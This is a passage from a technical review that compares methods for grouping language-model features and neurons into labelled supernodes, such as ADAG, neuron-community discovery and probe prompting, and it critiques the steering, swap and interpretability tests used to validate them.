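ADAG averages over prompts, so it needs a set of related ones. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions about capitals, 150 rewordings of the jailbreak prompt and 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers. Tracing all the sums took about six hours on four GPUs, so computing time isn't much of an obstacle, but someone has to write or find the prompts. This makes ADAG a poor fit for a survey like that of Patel and colleagues, who annotated 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In principle it could run on a single prompt, but each similarity would rest on a handful of tokens and about five outputs, and many neurons with different roles would look the same.

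ADAG assigns each neuron to one group for all 50 questions, so its groups mean the same thing throughout the set. Probe prompting groups each prompt's features separately, and it put some features under "Say (Austin)" on one question and "Say (Sacramento)" on another. In ADAG, a group labelled "capital city first token" appears in the graphs for questions about Texas, California and Georgia. This is probably the better way to group neurons that promote capitals in general.

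The groups can also be more specific to the task than general descriptions allow. Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to explain addition. ADAG's groups for addition include one named "sums near 42", which is active mainly when the answer is about 40 or 140, and another for even sums.

A shared set of groups also adds clutter. Several of the 25 groups in the Dallas graph have names such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada". Arora and colleagues note that many such groups are weak and hardly affect the answer. A group gets its name from its behaviour over the whole set, so it can appear in the Dallas graph under that name when only a few of its neurons are slightly active. The main diagram from Arora and colleagues shows only the strongest links, which hides most of this clutter.

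The last step of the score averages only over prompts where both neurons appear, which can hide that one neuron is much more general than the other. Suppose a neuron for Texas appears only on the Dallas question, while a neuron for states in general appears on all 50 prompts. Their score depends only on the Dallas question, where the two may behave almost identically. Dividing by all 50 prompts would reduce a score of 0.72 to 0.014, but it would also penalize every pair of rare neurons, including those that belong together. A better compromise might be to divide by the number of prompts on which at least one of the two appears, as Cao and colleagues do when they count how often features share a supernode. Even with the original score, spectral clustering may group the general neuron correctly, because it has strong links to other general neurons.

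For the same reason, adding prompts might not separate a Dallas neuron from a Texas neuron. On a question about Houston, the Texas neuron would appear and the Dallas neuron wouldn't, so the new prompt wouldn't change their score. It would instead link the Texas neuron to the Houston neurons, probably producing one larger group for Texas and its cities.

### Describing a group by its average

Once the groups are fixed, ADAG averages the profiles of each group's members and uses the averages to describe the group. For the input side, a language model reads prompts with the most influential tokens marked and describes what they have in common. For the output side, a model reads each prompt with its possible continuations, scored from −10 for strong suppression to 10 for strong promotion. In both cases, a second model tries to predict the scores from the description alone, to test its quality.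 ADAG can write 20 candidate descriptions and keep the best. On this test, its descriptions of hand-made groups compared well with a human expert's. Finally, a model reads all the descriptions together and gives each group a distinctive name of one to three words.

Averaging makes the description short but hides differences between members. If half of a group's neurons promote answers about Ohio and the other half promote answers about Oklahoma, the average looks the same as if every neuron promoted both. If two members have opposite effects on "Austin", the average shows little effect, so a low share of opposing pairs matters for the labels as well as for the grouping. Reporting how much the members vary around the average would let a reader tell these cases apart.

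The names are less stable than the groups. Arora and colleagues print two lists of names for the capital groups, and the names often differ. The group named "small state names" in one list is "Delaware Wyoming" in the other, and "Oklahoma Tulsa" becomes "Ohio Oklahoma". Some input descriptions are also poor, and one opens with a nonsense word. Friedman and Song note that ADAG changes the evidence used for grouping but still relies on language models to write and score the labels. A reader who needs to be sure what a group does should check its profiles, which are only lists of tokens and numbers.

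### Groups from millions of prompts

A newer method drops the need for a hand-picked set of related prompts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for neurons in the Llama 3.1 8B base model that are repeatedly important together. They work mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used ten million prompts from web text, Wikipedia and mathematics pages. At the last token of each prompt, they score every neuron by

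score = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's top prediction. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and count how often each pair appears together.

Some neurons are important on almost every prompt, so raw counts of shared prompts would be misleading. Two neurons that each appear on 1,000 of the ten million prompts would share an average of 0.1 prompts by chance, so 50 shared prompts would be striking. Two that each appear on a million prompts would share 100,000 by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore link neurons according to how far the count exceeds chance, and use the Leiden algorithm to find tightly linked groups, which they call communities.

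Gradient scores were tested against neurons that earlier work had identified as part of an addition mechanism. The 40 top-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. This is decent evidence for gradient scores in general. ADAG also depends on them, but computes its gradients differently.

Instead of a preset number of groups, Leiden uses a resolution setting that controls how tightly linked a group must be. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six settings and pooled the results, because no single setting suited every mechanism. They counted a prompt as explained if, in at least one layer, removing a community changed the prediction and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in that layer preserved the prediction. No single setting explained more than 5.7% of new prompts, and all six together explained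 10.3%, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This suggests that ADAG, which uses one number of groups for a whole set of prompts, also misses groups that a finer or coarser division would find.

The communities are more like reusable groups of neurons than supernodes for a particular graph. One has six neurons that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an", and another has eight that help with addition. An analyst could look up which communities the neurons in a new graph belong to, much as Cao and colleagues hoped to reuse their modular groups. But communities that represent the steps analysts usually want to see may be rare. When a language model classified the communities found at one setting, common phrases made up 42.3%, while retrieval and computation made up 3.7%.

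The score also discards information that ADAG keeps. It takes an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that promote the prediction from neurons that suppress it, and the two kinds can join the same community if they are often important together. It doesn't record which tokens drive a neuron. Because Shilov and colleagues look only at the last token, they also miss mechanisms that span several positions, such as a neuron that responds to "Dallas" early in the prompt and passes the state on to the end. At each setting, every neuron belongs to one community, although it may take part in several mechanisms. ADAG shares this limitation, so neither method has a suitable group for a neuron that works on both Ohio and Oklahoma.

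## Testing a supernode by intervening on it

A supernode's label implies effects that can be tested by intervening on the model. If a group represents Texas, weakening it should make "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt, and activating it on a question about another state should push the answer towards Austin. Grouping methods don't test these effects while forming groups. They compare descriptions, texts, probe responses or gradients, and even ADAG's gradients only estimate a neuron's effect, so a group can look coherent without doing what its label suggests.

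One example is the addition problems on which Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse. They grouped the features for about 200 sums, then tested 20 of the graphs. In each test, they gave a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, only one of which was for a feature in the group. They report that the model found the right feature 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to a mechanism of arithmetic. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, or to numbers in general.

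Researchers test a supernode by steering it, which means changing its members' activations during a run and watching the output. Steering in the wrong direction can make a useful feature look useless. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses toy models whose true features are known. Its code at first pushed every learned feature in the positive direction, including one that pointed opposite to its true counterpart. The model's output threshold cut off the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

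Switching off a single feature can also give misleading results. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's persona, points out that other features may carry the same concept, and that the model may recompute the concept at another token. Steering a whole group of features reduces the first problem, but strong steering puts the model into states that ordinary text rarely produces.

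### Swapping one entity for another

Making an answer less likely is weak evidence, because almost any damage to the model can do that. Birardi and Paulo use a stronger test, in which they try to replace one answer with another specific answer by intervening on the supernodes from probe prompting.

Each question has three fields: the thing named in the prompt, the unstated middle step, and the answer. These are city, state and capital for state capitals; character, book and author for books; product, company and founder for products; and painting, painter and the painter's first name for paintings.

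A swap from Indiana to Minnesota, for example, works as follows:

1. The software takes the supernodes for Indiana from the graph for "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", and those for Minnesota from the graph for a Minnesota city.
2. It runs the model on the Fort Wayne prompt, which normally gives "Indianapolis".
3. For each Indiana feature, it multiplies the feature's original activation by −2 and adds the result to the residual stream along the feature's decoder vector. For each Minnesota feature, it does the same with a multiplier of 20.
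4. It lets the model write ten tokens and checks whether the answer has changed to Saint Paul. In this case, it had.

Attention is free to change throughout the intervention. The attribution graph was computed with attention frozen, which guarantees some direct effects on the output. When attention can change, the heads can undo the intervention's effect, so a successful swap is stronger evidence.

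Birardi and Paulo count a swap as a hit if the ten tokens contain the full target answer, if the first token is a piece of it, or if any longer word from it appears, so "Harper" is enough for Nelle Harper Lee. They adopted this rule after a stricter one rejected many correct answers that came a token late or with different punctuation. The looser rule lets in some doubtful cases. For example, one swap between paintings counts as a hit although the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and the original painter's name, "Georges", still dominated. The same rule applies to the controls, so it shouldn't favour the supernodes much, but the hit rates are probably on the high side.

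### Two controls

A swap could succeed just because it changes many features at once. To test this, Birardi and Paulo build three random controls for each swap. Each control uses features from outside every supernode related to the question, with the same number of features and the same spread over layers as the swap.

A second control tests whether the supernodes work only because they contain influential nodes. Birardi and Paulo add up the influence of the features that the supernode swap suppressed, then take features from the source graph in order of influence, ignoring labels, until they reach the same total. They do the same for the amplified features in the target graph, then steer both sets with the usual multipliers.

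The random control sets have the right number of features but may have much less influence, while the top-influence sets have the right influence but fewer features. On the Dallas graph, the 21 most influential features carry slightly more influence than the roughly 97 that an average supernode swap amplified. A set of unrelated features with the same size, layers and influence would be a stricter control than either, though the graph may not contain enough influential features outside the supernodes to build one.

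### Results in four domains

Birardi and Paulo tried every ordered pair within each family of questions. The table gives the share of pairs on which each method produced the target answer.

| Domain | Pairs | Supernodes | Matched random | Top influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
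| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes won by a wide margin in three domains. The result for paintings is less clear, because the top-influence run covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the supernodes succeeded 16.1% of the time, and a paired test gave p = 0.23, so the difference could be due to chance. Birardi and Paulo suggest that a first name such as "Claude" is a poor target because it has many associations besides Monet. The paintings graphs also had the highest rate of error nodes (17%), so the interventions could reach less of the computation.

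Swaps towards Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked, probably because the model gives their capitals a low probability even without an intervention. A failed swap may therefore reflect the model's poor knowledge, while other failures come from a group that mixes several things.

The comparison doesn't include any other automatic grouping method. The results therefore show that probe prompting finds features relevant to the concept, but not whether its groups are better than those from ADAG or from a language model that sorts descriptions. The same swaps could test this, since they would work with any method's groups.

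### How much comes from choosing afterwards

The 72.8% for state capitals depends on choices that Birardi and Paulo made after seeing which swaps worked. They could steer any one, any two, or all three of the fields, giving seven versions of each swap, and they kept the best version for each pair of states. If a swap still failed, they searched for a better multiplier. The table separates these steps.

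| Supernodes steered | State capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| The best fixed choice of fields for the domain | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| The best choice for each pair | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| The best choice, after a search over strength | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |

For state capitals, the largest jump comes from choosing the fields separately for each pair. The best fixed choice, the state and the capital without the city, works on fewer than half of the pairs. The first two rows show how often the labels work without tuning.

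Searching over strengths adds little. The search tries multipliers from 0.1 to 20 and stops at the first one that succeeds, then tries up to six more values around the point where the output starts to change sharply. The successful values cluster around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. Multipliers of 50 to 200 did not make any of 80 nearly successful swaps succeed.

Adding the input field usually made the results worse. For books, steering the book and author gave a rate of 66.7%, and adding the character reduced it to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo explain that the character's features represent what the model reads, not what it should produce. Too much steering is also partly responsible, since searching for a better strength with all three fields raised the rate for states from 31.4% to 43.1%. But the same search raised the rate for books to only 15.6%, so too much steering can't be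 the whole explanation.

Steering each field on its own tests a different claim. Steering only the answer field amplifies features that promote the target's name, so success mostly confirms that a "say X" label is right. Steering only the middle field is a better test of reasoning, because the model still has to get from the middle step to the answer. Steering only the state worked on 24.1% of pairs at the default strength, and steering only the capital worked on 19.8%. For books, steering only the book worked on 63.3% of pairs, and steering only the author worked on 10.0%. The book result is good evidence that the groups for books contain the middle step and that the model uses it to find the author.

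### Did the controls have the same freedom?

The supernodes' best result was picked from seven versions and the random control's from three sets, while the top-influence control had only one. Birardi and Paulo still call the comparison symmetric because they search over strengths for every method and also report the random control's best attempt.

In an earlier run on the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo let the top-influence control choose among fields too. Texas was the target, and each of the other 49 states was a source. The 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded on 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states. When Birardi and Paulo reran the control with one fixed set, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. They report the second run as the fair one.

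Neither control run is a quite fair comparison. The run without a choice of fields gets fewer attempts than the supernodes, and the run with that choice depends on the labels, because the software used the supernode names to sort the influential features into fields. About 90% of the 21 most influential features were in the labelled supernodes anyway. The most likely explanation is that sorting the features by meaning accounts for much of the result, and that once they are sorted, the most influential ones do about as well as the full groups. This is still evidence that the labels are useful, since the sorting relied on them.

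The simplest fix is to compare the methods without choosing which fields to steer. Steering all three fields at the default strength gave 31.5% for states, while the top-influence control got 4.2% even with a search over strengths. This gap is smaller than the headline one but still more than sevenfold. For books, the same comparison gives 5.6% against 4.4%, so the supernodes' advantage there depends on leaving out the character.

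Birardi and Paulo report two different scores for the random control for states. The best attempt over three random sets and many strengths scored 0.7%, but a single random set at the default strength scored 4.6%. The best of several attempts can't score lower than the average attempt under the same rules, so the two figures must come from different scoring. If 4.6% is right, a control with seven independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 28% of pairs, which is well below 69.8% but not negligible.

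A better test would choose the fields on some swaps and measure success on others. The best fields depend mainly on the target state, and the same fields often work for many source states. Birardi and Paulo could therefore pick the fields for swaps to Minnesota using half of the source states and report the hit rate on the other half. Their published data should be enough for this.

### When the original answer disappears

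The random sets rarely produced the target answer, but they often removed the source answer. At the default strength, with all three fields, the labelled supernodes removed the source answer on 92.8% of state pairs, and the random sets did so on 83.4%. In the other domains, the random sets removed it more often than the supernodes did: 88.1% against 64.4% for books, 87.4% against 64.4% for products, and 74.4% against 37.8% for paintings.

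This would be expected if the model's answer depends on many parts working together, since disturbing any large set of features can break it. But producing a particular new answer requires features that represent that answer specifically. The labelled swaps often broke the answer without replacing it. For states, this happened on 63.3% of pairs.

In any study that suppresses a group of features, a drop in the answer's probability shows very little about the group's label unless there is a matched random control. The output that replaces the answer is more informative.

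### Steering the intermediate hop

Patel and colleagues steered the hop supernodes from their 100 capital-city prompts by setting the activations to zero, then to twice their normal values. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. They excluded from this test any prompt where the software had failed to match the supernode's name to the hop, as with "Portuguese" and "Portugal".

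The increase is the more convincing result, because damage to the model would seldom make a correct answer more likely. Encouragingly, doubling the hop helped on prompts where the model was wrong, which suggests that the model had the right state or country but represented it too weakly. The multipliers are also mild. Doubling an activation keeps the model much closer to its normal states than multiplying it by 20.

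The test has no random control, and it doesn't separate a hop group from other helpful groups. Doubling a general "say a capital" group might also make the correct answer more likely. A swap would be a stricter test, because replacing the India group with one for Japan should change the answer to "Tokyo", not just lower the model's confidence in "New Delhi".

### Switching off ADAG's groups

Arora and colleagues set every neuron in one group to zero, one group at a time, on three of their capital questions. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The groups that matter most changed the answer in the way their labels suggest:

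| Group switched off | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Without the "Dallas Texas" supernode, the model still predicts a place in the southern United States but is much less certain which one. Without "capital city first token", it names the state instead of its capital, which resembles what Lindsey and colleagues saw when they suppressed their "say a capital" group. These specific errors make the result fairly persuasive even without a random control.

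Turning off any one of the other 21 groups in the graph had little effect, leaving "Austin" between 94.1% and 96.9%. Some of these groups, such as "Hawaii Hilo", are probably irrelevant. Others may matter but have backups. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, for example, turning off "Los Angeles California" left Sacramento at 89.1%, compared with about 93% when unrelated groups were off. The model may recover the state from neurons in other groups, or the group may do little. Turning off pairs of groups would help tell these cases apart.

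Some labels also fit the results less well on other questions. When asked for Georgia's capital, the model usually answers "Georgia" and gives "Atlanta" a probability of only about 33%. Removing "not[southern capitals]" should make "Atlanta" more likely, since Atlanta is a southern capital, but its probability fell to 26.6%. Removing "not[direct capital answers]" cut it to 15.9%. The labels could still be right if both groups suppress "Georgia" even more strongly than "Atlanta", since the two words compete for probability. The change in each word's logit would show whether this happened, but the results include only probabilities.

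Arora and colleagues also steered groups in their jailbreak study. Switching off or doubling a single group could make harmful medical advice much rarer or much more common.

### Choosing features through the graph or by co-activation

None of these experiments compares automatic grouping methods. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) come closest in *DifFRACT*, although they study image generation. They trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in a few steps, and built attribution graphs for its features.

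In one experiment, Mazur and colleagues used a model that usually draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. They found a feature that is active on red regions of the image and suppressed it along with three other features. They always suppressed four features in total and varied only how they chose the other three. For each selection method, they generated 240 images from eight prompts, and one annotator who didn't know which method was used judged every image.

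| How they chose the three companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No companions, only the red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Strongest activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The unmodified model drew the requested colour 36.2% of the time. The graph's lead over co-activation on colour is not statistically significant. Its more interesting advantage is that it ruined the object less often, but when a vision-language model judged the same images, this gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

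The graph outperformed co-activation on two other image models. It fixed the colour in 81.9% of cases against 62.7% on FLUX.1[dev], and in 65.7% against 41.4% on SD3.5-medium. It also destroyed fewer objects on both. A vision-language model was the only judge of these results.

This is modest evidence for grouping features by their effects rather than by when they fire, which is the basis of Deng and colleagues' components. The test favours the graph somewhat, because the researchers picked its three companions by hand and had already used them successfully on three of the eight prompts. It also covers only four features, chosen to fix one fault, so it provides little evidence about how to divide a whole graph into groups.

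### What a group's success leaves open

When a group passes a test, the result applies to its members together, and some of them may contribute nothing. On the Dallas graph, groups an analyst made by hand succeeded on 38 of the 49 source states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups, while amplifying only a small fraction of the features. Many features in the automatic groups may therefore be unnecessary, at least for this purpose.

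Ranking a supernode's members by influence may not identify the important ones. In one set of swaps towards Facebook, the target groups contained 67 features. Birardi and Paulo amplified only the top one, three, five or ten by influence, at strengths from 20 to 200, and never got "Mark Zuckerberg". Amplifying all 67 together did produce it. The small sets may have left out features that matter, or the strengths may have been too high for sets of that size. Birardi and Paulo also didn't test any size between 10 and 67, so the experiment doesn't show that all 67 were needed.

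Testing members one at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that seems to keep cats out of images of dogs. Reversing it never turned a dog into a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. Because the strengths also changed, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of combining the interventions, but someone testing features individually would probably have dismissed the cat-suppressing feature.

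A successful swap also provides little evidence about where one supernode should end and another begin, because it steers whole fields, and a field can contain several supernodes. If the state field includes both "Texas" and "Say (Texas)", merging them would not change the swap's result, so the swap can't confirm the distinction that the naming rules are mainly meant to preserve.

A researcher could learn more with the same tools by splitting a group at random into two halves and steering each half separately. If the group has one role, both halves should push the model towards the same answer, though perhaps more weakly than the whole group does. If one half does nothing, or the halves produce different answers, the group needs re-examining. Repeating the split a few times takes far fewer runs than removing the members of a 67-feature group one by one, and it is less likely to miss features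 that work only together.

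## Do automatic groups match those drawn by analysts?

A swap can succeed with groups that no analyst would draw, because it only requires the right features to be somewhere in the steered set. Anyone who wants to use automatic groups in place of an analyst's work therefore also needs to know whether they resemble hand-made ones. Patel and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on 15 graphs. The other teams that compared their method with an analyst's work did so only on the Dallas question.

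### Two detection scores on 15 graphs

The 15 hand-annotated graphs come from a demonstration notebook in *circuit-tracer*. They all trace Gemma-2-2B on short prompts, and the Dallas question isn't one of them. Three prompts ask which sport Michael Jordan plays, in English, French and Spanish. Two ask for the season after spring, in French and Spanish, and three are analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: US:". Four depend on grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The last three are two single-digit sums and an acronym.

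At the pruning threshold that Patel and colleagues used, a graph has roughly 585 features. The analysts grouped about 34 of them per graph, in six or seven groups. To compare these groups with their pipeline's, Patel and colleagues had a language model describe every member of a group and then condense the descriptions into one description of the whole group. They did this for analysts' groups and automatic groups alike, and gave the result to a judge, also a language model, in two tests:

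- **Feature detection.** The judge sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, only one of which belongs to a member of the group. It has to pick the member. Guessing gives 10%.
- **Text detection.** The judge sees the group's description and ten texts. Five of them activate members of the group, and the other five activate features outside it. It has to pick the five that belong. Guessing gives 50%.

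The wrong options in both tests come from ungrouped features in the same graph. Patel and colleagues ran every question with five random seeds. They averaged the results over the groups in each graph and then over the 15 graphs, so every graph counts equally, however many groups it has.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Members per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
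| Analysts | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 11.6 |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |

The runs on the top 50 and top 100 features give the fairest comparison because they produce groups about the same size as the analysts' groups. Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the analysts' groups or slightly more so.

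They also repeated the test with two other judges, in case GPT-5 mini was favouring its own work.

| Judge | Feature detection: analysts | Feature detection: pipeline | Text detection: analysts | Text detection: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% | 93.4% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 93.3% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

The whole-graph pipeline beats the analysts by about 27 points on feature detection with every judge. On text detection, the analysts score slightly higher with two of the three judges, so this score is best read as a tie. Group size doesn't explain the gap on feature detection. When Patel and colleagues counted only groups with at least four members, the analysts scored 69.2% and the pipeline 92.9%.

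Changing the judge tests only for bias in the judging. GPT-5 mini still produced the pipeline's groups, using feature descriptions it had also written.

### What the scores reward

The pipeline forms its groups from the same kind of description that the feature-detection judge reads, so feature detection checks whether a group looks coherent from the evidence that produced it. The comparisons by Birardi and by Arora and colleagues had a similar problem, but here the groups are compared with those of a person who worked from different evidence. Analysts look at edges, neighbouring nodes and the prompt, and they may merge two features whose descriptions have little in common. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group from Claude included a feature for the word "synergy", which a judge that reads descriptions would probably count as a mistake.

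Patel and colleagues also replaced the analysts' group names with generated ones, which makes the comparison uniform but leaves out part of the analysts' work. An analyst's name for a group describes what its members have in common on this prompt, which is often the most useful thing about the group. A model that condenses five dissimilar descriptions without knowing why an analyst grouped them will tend to write something vague.

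The method also bases each group's description on all of its members, including the one the judge has to find. This is probably why random groups score 22.1% rather than 10%, since a description of a few unrelated features can mention each of them. This should help small groups most, so it can't explain the high score of the whole-graph pipeline, whose groups are the largest. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem in their test by writing the caption from a random half of each group and testing the judge on the other half.

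The wrong options may explain more of that high score. Suppose that 40 of a graph's 585 features are about basketball. An analyst who wants a short diagram might put five of them in a "basketball" group and stop there. If the analyst groups 34 features in all, 551 remain, and 35 of those are also about basketball. Some of the nine wrong options will then fit the group as well as the right one does. If a share p of the ungrouped features are lookalikes of this kind, and the judge recognizes every basketball feature but has to guess between them, its expected score is

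(1 − (1 − p)^10) / (10p)

With p = 35/551 (about 0.064), the score is 76% even though the analyst's group is perfectly coherent. A pipeline that processes the whole graph would probably put all 40 features in the group, leaving no lookalikes, so the same judge would score 100%.

This affects text detection much less, because one lookalike can make at most one of the judge's five picks wrong. With the same numbers, the expected score is about 95%. Lookalikes would therefore produce a large gap on the first score and a small one on the second, which matches the pattern in the table.

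In the table, the pipeline's feature detection score barely changes between the top 50 and the top 200 features, then jumps to 93.4% on the whole graph. The whole-graph run is the only one in which GPT-5 mini has read every feature that could become a wrong option. The number of groups is nearly the same in the top-200 and whole-graph runs, at 8.1 and 8.3, so the jump probably comes more from easier wrong options than from better groups.

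But lookalikes can't explain why the top-50 run beats the analysts by 14 points. That run leaves about as many features ungrouped as the analysts do, so its wrong options should be about as hard to rule out. The gap more likely comes from grouping by descriptions.

Both scores also fail to test whether the judge can tell one group from another, because the wrong options always come from ungrouped features. If the pipeline merged "Texas" with "say Texas", neither kind of feature would appear among the wrong options, and the merged group could still score well. Even a single group of all 208 relevant features might do well, since most of the remaining features would be grammar and noise. The groups for addition could likewise score well without showing how the model adds. Cao and colleagues took their wrong options from the other supernodes, which makes the test harder and makes the score depend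 on where the boundaries lie. Testing the analysts' groups that way would be more informative than adding a fourth judge.

### The graphs side by side

Patel and colleagues also print eight of the 15 graphs from the run on the top 100 features next to the analysts' versions. The two versions usually have the same broad structure. On the English basketball prompt, both have a group for basketball between the player's name and the answer. On "Mexico:peso :: US:", both have one group for currency and another for the United States.

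The differences are mostly in how finely the pipeline divides the features:

- On the Spanish basketball prompt, the pipeline has a separate group for Spanish-language context.
- On the French one, it adds a "say football" group, which competes with the right answer.
- On one of the season prompts, it finds a "say summer" group where the analysts have a general one for seasons and times of year.
- On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separates countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, which the analysts combine into broader groups.

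These distinctions are reasonable, and some may be improvements, particularly the "say summer" group, whose name describes the step a reader would want to see.

But all eight graphs are for basketball, season and analogy prompts. The gallery leaves out the four grammar prompts, the two sums and the acronym, where the pipeline's rules are most likely to produce something different from an analyst's diagram. On "The keys on the cabinet", for example, the important fact is that "keys" is plural, and GPT-5 mini is instructed to put most grammatical features in "Ungrouped" unless the prompt is about grammar. It is hard to tell from averages over all 15 graphs whether it applied that exception, but scores for each prompt would show this.

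### How much of the graph a diagram keeps

Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with an analyst's in two other ways, both on the Dallas graph. The first uses replacement and completeness, the two standard scores for how much of the model's computation a diagram covers. Both scores treat every feature outside the diagram as an error node, so its influence counts as unexplained.

Replacement looks at whole paths from the prompt to the output. If T is the influence that reaches the output from the input tokens through the features in the diagram, and E is the influence that starts at error nodes, then

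replacement = T / (T + E)

Completeness looks at one node at a time. If I(n) is the influence of node n on the output, and s(n) is the share of n's input that comes from tokens or from other features in the diagram, then

completeness = Σ I(n) · s(n) / Σ I(n)

where n runs over the features in the diagram and the output itself, which has an influence of 1.

Replacement counts a path as lost if one link is missing, but completeness gives partial credit for the rest of the path. The simplified Dallas graph used earlier to explain pruning shows the difference. "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 40% from Texas, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from Texas and half from "say a capital". If the Texas feature gets all of its input from the token "Dallas" and an analyst leaves out "say a capital", the paths that still connect the prompt to the output carry 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5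 = 0.7 of the influence, so replacement is 0.7. The output and Texas are fully explained, and "say Austin" is half explained. Their influences are 1, 0.7 and 0.6, so completeness is (1 + 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2.3 = 0.87.

| Dallas graph | Features | Groups | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 21 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The automatic diagram covers more of the computation but uses 22 times as many features. The analyst's 21 features reach a completeness of 0.70, which seems very good for so few. The analyst's groups average about four features, so a reader can check every member, while the automatic groups average 57.

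Neither formula depends on how the features are grouped. In the simplified graph, merging Texas with "say Austin" or swapping their labels would leave both scores unchanged. The table therefore shows that probe prompting kept more of the graph than the analyst did, which follows almost directly from keeping 458 features. It doesn't show which of the two grouped its features better. Scoring the 21 most influential features alongside the analyst's 21 would at least test the analyst's choice of features fairly.

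### Swaps with the analyst's groups

The second comparison used entity swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states and the analyst's groups for 38, a difference well within chance.

However, the design mixes the two kinds of group. The analyst had annotated only the Dallas graph, so there were no hand-made groups for the 49 source states. In both conditions, the software suppressed the source state using the automatic groups, which average about 1,250 features per state, and only the amplified features differed. The 38 successes therefore came from automatic suppression combined with hand-made amplification, and they don't show how well a fully hand-made swap would work. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge this. The problem is limited, because suppression is the easier half of a swap.

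The amplified half does say something about the analyst's choices.

| Amplified features | Source states that gave Austin | Features amplified per run | Median successful strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Analyst | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Analyst's features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | |

The analyst's groups did nearly as well as the automatic ones with 1/24 as many features, and they typically needed only half the strength. Only the analyst's groups succeeded on Missouri and North Dakota, and only the automatic groups succeeded on Colorado.

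The last row is the most interesting because, unlike replacement and completeness, its result depends on how the analyst divided the features as well as on which ones the analyst chose. Birardi and Paulo kept the analyst's 22 features (their main comparison counts 21) but shuffled the group labels, so the software amplified the wrong features when it looked for those of the state or the capital. All 49 swaps failed. The test is imperfect because the shuffled sets had less than a third of the influence of the correct ones, and weaker features would be expected to do less. Still, 49 failures are hard to explain if the analyst's labels carried no information. Shuffling the labels of the automatic groups would show whether those labels carry information too, and the software could run that test on all 50 states.

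### Labels for groups that a person made

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with a person on the narrower task of describing eight hand-built groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit, such as "Texas", "say Austin" and "say a location". An expert and a language model saw the same evidence about each group. Each wrote one description of what drives the group and another of what the group does to the output.

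In ADAG's usual test, a second model then predicted scores from each description, and the description's rating was the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, with 1 as a perfect match.

| | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the group (mean of eight) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output (mean of eight) | 0.648 | 0.812 |

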